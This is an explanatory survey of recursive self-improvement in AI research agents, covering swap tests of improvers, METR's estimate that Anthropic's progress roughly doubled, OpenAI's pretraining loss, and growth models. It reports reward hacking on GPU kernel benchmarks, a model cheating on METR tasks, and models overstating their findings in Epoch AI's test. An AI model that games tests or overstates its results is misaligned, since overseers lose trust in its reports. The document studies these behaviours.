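Four outside benchmarks provide much stronger evidence, because they played no part in choosing the agents. ALE-Bench consists of optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench of research tasks in existing codebases. On WeatherBench 2, the agents improved the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of work absent from the search. The numbered agents below are the ones that the 47th and 85th proposals produced, and higher scores are better:

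| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Agent 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Agent 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent by more than three standard errors on the first three benchmarks. On WeatherBench 2, it reached nearly the same large gain in all three attempts, while the starting and human-built agents each came close at most once. Its lead over the human-built agent was clear on ALE-Bench, small on MLE-Bench and tiny on FML-Bench. Srikanth and colleagues tested only agents from the main run this way, so the results show that AIDE² can produce a better research agent, but not how reliably it does.

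Most of the improvement on outside benchmarks came by the 47th proposal. Agent 85 did better than agent 47 on ALE-Bench and about the same on the other three benchmarks.

### What changed in the research agent

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into its prompts. Agent 85 spread its attempts over five strategies, such as an aggressive rewrite or a simple, robust design. Every five steps, it also continued from its best solution under a different strategy, which helped when the current one had stopped making progress.

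The modified agent replaced the full history with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically one-seventh the size of the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about one-fiftieth the size on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. This left more of a fixed budget for new attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts had failed with errors, it also included as many as three recurring error messages in its prompts.

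At least one accepted rule, which penalized unusually high scores in case they were lucky, never changed which solution the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks.

The new harness also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per attempt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in agent 85's harness, higher than the 1,796 that the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored in the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness made little difference to Fable 5.

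### Less reward hacking

Selecting agents for high scores could have made them more inclined to exploit bad tests. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this using GPU kernels, small programs that carry out the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. The agent had to make a kernel run faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the kernel to its intended use in a program that trains a real model.

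A result counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in the isolated test but either crashed in the training program or kept less than half of that speedup there. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for agent 47, 32% for agent 85 and 39% for the human-built agent.

There were 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the fall from 55% to 32% is nine fewer cases, which is probably more than luck. The seven-point lead over the human-built agent is only three cases. The definition also includes honest failures, in which an agent wrongly expects its kernel to work everywhere.

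The researchers did not establish which change reduced the rate. It may have been an instruction that agent 85 includes whenever it asks for code, which tells the model that hidden data will decide the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalize. If so, hiding the scores used to select agents may have helped the loop produce a useful instruction. Selecting agents on their public scores would have been less likely to produce it.

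### The swap test in AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether agent 47 was a better improver than the human-built agent that had produced it. They call this an ignition test, because a self-improved agent should take over the outer loop only if it does the job better. Both outer agents started with agent 47 as the research agent, and each did three runs of 50 proposals.

The average final grade was 0.780 with agent 47 in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Agent 47's runs got close to their final grade after about 20 proposals, compared with about 40 for the other runs, but the results varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion from this difference either.

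With three runs per improver, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference about three times the typical variation between runs. Detecting a difference equal to that variation would take about 17 runs per improver. At the speed of the main run, a run of 50 proposals takes about four days, so 34 runs would take more than four months if done one after another. The final grades also came from the tasks that guided the search, so a stricter test would compare the resulting agents on outside benchmarks, at further expense.

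Even a precise tie would not show whether the loop had produced a better improver than the one it started with. The test compared agent 47 with a human-built agent that took two years to engineer, not with the simple agent the loop started from. Agent 47 could be a far better improver than that starting agent and still only match the human-built one. A third set of runs, with the starting agent as the improver, would settle the question.

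### Learning from the experience of editing

In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), the improver changes because each new version of the agent makes the next edit. The agent reads records of earlier editing sessions, including failed actions, and looks for weaknesses in its own code. It never receives a benchmark score during the search. Two lineages of the agent develop in parallel for ten generations and can read each other's latest records. One focuses on missing capabilities, and the other on changing course when a plan fails.

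The resulting agents did better on average than the starting agent with both model families and on all three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, one agent raised the success rate from 43.8% to 55.1% with the GPT models, and another raised it from 65.2% to 73.0% with DeepSeek's. The searches cost $6.52 and $4.03.

To test the value of a changing improver, Yang and colleagues ran another version in which the starting agent made every edit. They also ran one in which the agent could not read earlier records. These are the average success rates of the two final agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

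| Version | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Full method | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| No earlier records | 74.2% | 83.8% |

Keeping the improver fixed lowered the score by 1.7 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek, or 4 and 7 fewer solutions out of 240 attempts. The result agrees in direction with Darwin's, but the differences are small and each version of the search ran only once, so luck could easily explain them. The comparison also measures the benefit of letting the improver change over ten generations, not how well the last improver would improve a common starting agent.

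The agents' tools give a more concrete reason to think that the improver changed for the better. In the sixth generation, one GPT lineage wrote a program for reading the long records of earlier sessions. In the seventh, it used this program to study the other lineage's work and copy a search tool from it. Later generations shortened the program's output and linked each result to the action that had produced it. The final agents never used the program on any of the 269 benchmark tasks that the researchers examined, so it was only a tool for improving agents. A benchmark score could not have shown that the agent had acquired it. A swap test could show whether the program leads to better edits or is just convenient.

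### Making the improvement procedure editable

In Darwin, a fixed procedure generates each agent's instructions on what to improve, so the instructions don't get better even as the agents get better at coding. If an agent's task is something other than coding, such as writing poetry, practice at the task may not help it edit itself at all.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed procedure. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including its own code. The meta agent can read earlier versions and their results, and it receives the number of rounds remaining. In their main experiments, the researchers kept the methods for choosing parents and scoring agents fixed.

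In these experiments, the meta agents developed a lasting memory and ways to track performance from one version to the next. On the coding exercises in Polyglot, hyperagents gained about as much as Darwin, so making the improvement procedure editable had no clear advantage there. It helped much more with reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, which Darwin's procedure was not designed for.

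Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also moved hyperagents from these two fields to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and found that they were still good at producing better task agents. This experiment alone was not a swap test, because the task agent moved along with the meta agent and might have been easier to improve. The November 2026 version of the paper reports an experiment that separates the two, and the meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. This is good evidence that a loop can learn something general about improving agents, but it is weaker evidence about coding agents, since the new task was grading mathematics.

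### Four matched comparisons

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers test this kind of claim. Of the 90 studies of recursive self-improvement in their audit, 26 claimed a better improver:

| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Same start, equal budgets | 4 |
| Same start, budgets not stated as equal | 3 |
| Changing improver against a frozen one over a run | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as freezing the evaluator | 9 |
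| None | 3 |

The proposed method came out ahead in 22 of the 23 comparisons, but most of these can't separate the improver from the agent it worked on. (AIDE² ran a matched swap test but isn't among the four, because its researchers did not claim a better improver.)

The oldest of the four is Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. An improver in STOP is a short program that takes a solution to some task, asks a language model for better ones, and returns the best it finds. Since the improver is itself a program, it can work on its own code:

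Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here L is the language model, and û scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to a set of sample tasks. The researchers then gave improvers from different rounds the same new tasks and starting solutions. The self-improved version did better than the original with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Recursion may therefore need a model that is already able to make useful changes to an improver.

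MetaRSI (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *MetaRSI / RSI2*) can change an agent's training data, harness and weights, and rewrite the procedures that propose those changes. Its swap test gave an original and an updated improver identical copies of one system. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the original added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2, with the same budget and protected test data. Of the four, this is the most direct evidence that an improver for AI systems got better. The experiments used coding and science questions with checkable answers.

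The other two are less relevant to coding. *Sivia* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws overview figures for machine learning papers. It learns both a drawing skill and an updater that revises the skill. When the original and learned updaters each proposed a revision of the same skill, the learned updater's revision did better, with a gain of 9.90 points in how accurately the figures showed the required relations. But the comparison used one skill from one learning history, and people helped decide which updates to keep.

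Lee, Xu and colleagues had a model design workflows for research tasks, and compared the model before and after a round of training. Given the same tasks, the trained model was better at improving the workflows. This result depends on other models acting as judges, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that one of the two outside judges had also generated the artificial tasks. Although the system improved according to the judges, its results were flat on two benchmarks that run actual tests.

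The later improver therefore did better in three of the four comparisons, and STOP's result depended on the model. These results show that an improver can get better, at least in some settings. But researchers who find no improvement may be less likely to publish, and a single comparison between two improvers can't show whether progress continues.

### What would show compounding

Gains compound if each improvement to the improver makes the next one larger. To test this, researchers would need to save the improver after several rounds and give each saved version the same starting agents and budget. Let vₖ be the average gain on held-out tasks from the improver saved after round k. Here are two invented results, in percentage points:

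| | v₀ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement that fades | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Improvement that compounds | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 |

The improver gets better every round in both rows, but the steps shrink from 1.0 to 0.2 in the first and grow from 1.0 to 2.5 in the second. Seeing the difference requires at least three improvers, preferably more, each with enough runs to measure its gain precisely. The starting agents must also leave plenty of room for improvement, or the best improvers will all reach the same limit. Any comparison must also include the computing used to produce each improver, because a slightly better one might take ten times as much to find.

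One study in the audit, RSIFlow, came fairly close to this design. It gave improvers from rounds 0 to 4 the same initial agent and found that the improvers had become better, but it did not state that their budgets were equal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Even an improver that compounds need not make a loop accelerate, because the remaining improvements may get harder to find. Suppose each update multiplies an improver's gain on a fixed agent by m, while each round of the loop leaves an agent from which the same improver would gain only a fraction h of what it gained before. The gain from one round to the next then changes by a factor of

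m × h

In MetaRSI's swap test, the updated improver's gain was about 1.47 times the original's (7.2 versus 4.9), so m was about 1.47. If every update did that well and h were 0.6, each round would still gain 12% less than the one before, since 1.47 × 0.6 is 0.88. The gains would grow only if h were above 0.68. Knowing whether a loop will speed up therefore requires measuring both m and h. A swap test can measure m, and a run with a frozen improver can measure h, because any decline in that run's gains must come from the agents being improved.

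## AI agents at work on their own successors

An AI company that uses its coding agents to build its next model runs a much larger version of the same loop. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes code for the training runs that produce the next Claude, which then writes more of the code. People still choose the goals and decide what to release. A swap test would need two copies of the company, with the same staff and computing power but different agents. Without such a test, researchers have to rely on company records, tests of the agents' research skills, and how quickly new models improve.

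### What agents do at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Faster coding also speeds up only part of the job. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

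1 / (1 − f + f/s)

By Amdahl's law, if coding is half the job and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Code review is already a limit at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used the eightfold rise in merged code to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, though others at METR disagreed with the result. The discussion of his estimate raised the question of how merged code could rise so much. If coding had been half the job and each project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, engineers could finish at most twice as many projects, and so merge at most twice as much code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise would then mean that the other work also became faster or that engineers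 now use more code for each useful result. One commenter gave an example of the latter, saying their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

Staff estimates of the gain are lower. In a March 2026 survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

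Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) was comparing how quickly developers work with and without AI, and found that more of them now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without it. The developers who benefit most are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too low. Task times are also unreliable when a developer has several agents working at once.

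Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded. A judge from the same model family can share the agent's errors, as the experiments on mistaken judges showed, so the trend is more informative than the 76%.

### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These results depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.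 But the comparison between models is fair because they all start with the same code.

A second experiment gave agents more freedom. They had to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance (0%) and that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses in its products.

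Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

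Choosing moments when the researcher went wrong favors the model. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% figures held in general, the judge would prefer the model's choice more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. Anthropic concludes that Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals.

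OpenAI's "recursive self-improvement index" combines scores on tasks from its own research. According to The Decoder, the tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up kernels and training recipes, running machine learning experiments, and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The tasks are internal, so outsiders can't inspect them or test other models on them. Outsiders also don't know how hard the tasks are for people, so they can't tell how much a gain of 16.2 points speeds up research.

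OpenAI did not consider GPT-5.6 Sol close to running the company's research alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places every model in the family below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is lower than the "Critical" threshold. METR (2026) also concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It estimated Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time, at 71 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR had discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, which left no data for several of the longest tasks.

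### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Another way to measure AI's effect on research is to look at how quickly the company's models improve, rather than at individual tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with internal data. Anthropic invited the review, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR accepted no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

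Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR studied the company. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, including results for unreleased models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

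The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared the growth in this score since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
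| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judged overall that Anthropic's rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

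Much of the case for a doubling depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That explanation is hard to defend once internal models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope afterwards, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models. This fit the data quite well, with a new slope 1.63 times the old one. A jump and a faster trend would lead to very different forecasts for next year, but a few data points can't distinguish them well.

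Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR reports that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic says it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

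Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. They have some reason to, since METR disclosed the redactions and had criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger from Anthropic's models automating research was very low.

The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just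 under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

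### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR measured the doubling in the company's rate of progress and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI would be multiplying the company's progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

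METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation other than AI, did not cause the acceleration. Other explanations remain, such as a few unusually good ideas from people or an unusually slow period before October 2025. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration today to AI are redacted.

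METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So most of AI's effect on the research must come from helping people work faster.

Cotra estimated how much faster people must have become at improving software. Capability depends on software and training compute, and only software progress has sped up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, software must contribute three. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates that software progress has become two to three times as fast.

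Finding better software takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labor × experiment compute)

With compute growing as before, doubling the rate of discovery requires four times the labor, and tripling it requires nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find when researchers use them up faster, so Cotra settles on a speed-up of around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

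This calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. Its agreement with the staff's estimate is encouraging but weak evidence, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them. The calculation is more useful for showing the effect of bottlenecks, because even if researchers work ten times faster, the company's models improve only twice as fast.

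### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss is the average of −log p(token), as in imitation, but over ordinary text instead of an agent's trajectories. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in this kind of prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that companies should publish their models' loss so they can agree on shared safety standards.

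overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, going from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

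*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, compares the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fitted the points, with a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The usual scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

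A sevenfold faster decline in loss does not mean that research sped up sevenfold. The steep line covers less than a year and only some of the 13 models. The test also measures how well models predict one company's code, so training on more code like it could lower the loss without improving the models as much elsewhere.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, and notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the curve does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

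Loss can also break sharply from its trend while benchmark indices do not, as OpenAI's has. As a possible explanation, METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss would miss such a difference because it measures each prediction separately.

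The cause of the fall in loss is even less certain than the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem, which would explain the fall without any research by AI. On this account, a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, combined two years of human research with computing power the company had been unable to exploit. The timing fits, since March is just after the bend. Pachocki expects that AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but he doesn't give this as the reason for the 2026 results.

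### Agents asked to do the inventing

If AI were already supplying the ideas behind better training, agents should be able to invent a good new method on request. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested this by giving two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asking them to invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings.

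The overstatement could matter as much as the low scores. A laboratory that ran a thousand such agents would need people or other agents to check their confident reports, and checking was already the largest expense in most of the self-improvement methods that the RSI Tax study measured.

Neither model was the newest available when Epoch AI published its results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included information about the human method, so their scores partly reflect memory. This problem will recur because by the time a human discovery is important enough to serve as a test, the next models have usually been trained on text about it.

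Kirgis and colleagues avoided that problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by using two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all of the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions then judged the results as they might judge a paper, and rejected both. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the study predates GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of autumn 2026.

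These results are compatible with METR's, because an agent that can do the engineering but not judge the outcome could still greatly speed up a researcher who can judge it. The results are evidence that agents were not yet doing the most important research by themselves in mid-2026, and METR did not find that they were.

### When progress would feed on itself

A company that moves twice as fast because of AI may or may not go on to move four times as fast, depending partly on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose each doubling of all the research done so far yields r doublings of software efficiency, which is how much a company can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose also that agents do all the research, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the research they can do per month on the same chips.

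Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the agents work twice as fast. So the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

This is less than 1 when r is above 1, and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the agents keep getting better. (The product m × h in the previous section expressed a similar balance between a better improver and scarcer improvements.)

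If r is 1.5, the next doubling takes 1.59 times as much research, and the agents finish it in 1.59/2, or 0.79, of the time. If r is 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. Here is how many months each doubling would take if the first took a year:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 12 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| r = 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| r = 1.5, with fixed compute for experiments | 12 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 17.0 |

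If the pattern in the first row continued forever, an unlimited number of doublings would occur in less than five years. That can't happen, so some other limit has to slow the doublings eventually, and the dispute is about how soon.

The last row adds one such limit. As in Cotra's calculation, it assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, and holds compute fixed. Doubling the agents' labor then multiplies the pace of research by only √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling takes 1.59/1.41, or about 1.12, times as long as the one before, so progress slows down even with r at 1.5. It would accelerate only if r were above 2.

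A real company would probably fall between the first and last rows. It keeps buying chips, and more efficient software reduces the compute that many experiments need. But some experiments have to be large, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one, and a large training run takes time however quickly the agents prepared it. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the biggest runs. If a company needs the result of one run before it can plan the next, faster agents can shorten only the work between runs.

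Nobody knows r for this kind of research with much precision, and we can't infer it from METR's doubling without also measuring how much research people and agents put into each gain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

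### Forecasts and doubts

Some forecasters expect the acceleration to continue. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the recent speed-up compounds. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and possibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

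In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its AI timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so their forecast can't be more reliable than measurements like METR's.

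Recent forecasts have also been too low, if METR is right. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Such underestimates are a reason not to dismiss a doubling as implausible.

Nearly all the loops in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey improve a system against a fixed outside evaluator. Anthropic's research tests fit that description, because people chose each goal and decided what would count as success. Anthropic accepts that progress could stall if larger models and more data don't produce good research judgment, or if chips and electricity run short, though it thinks this unlikely. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. If so, agents could speed up research a great deal without choosing its direction.

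Salvaggio raises a different objection, about what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. An agent that edits its own harness is fairly easy to identify before and after the edit. When Claude helps to build the next Claude, the result is a new set of weights, and the old model continues unchanged. It is the company that improves from year to year, with its several thousand people, their models, their chips and the money to pay for them. This doesn't make the acceleration less real, but it changes what researchers would have to measure. A rising score for each new Claude shows that the company is getting better at building models. To find out how much of that ability comes from the agents, researchers would have to test how well the company builds models without them, or how well the agents build models without the people.
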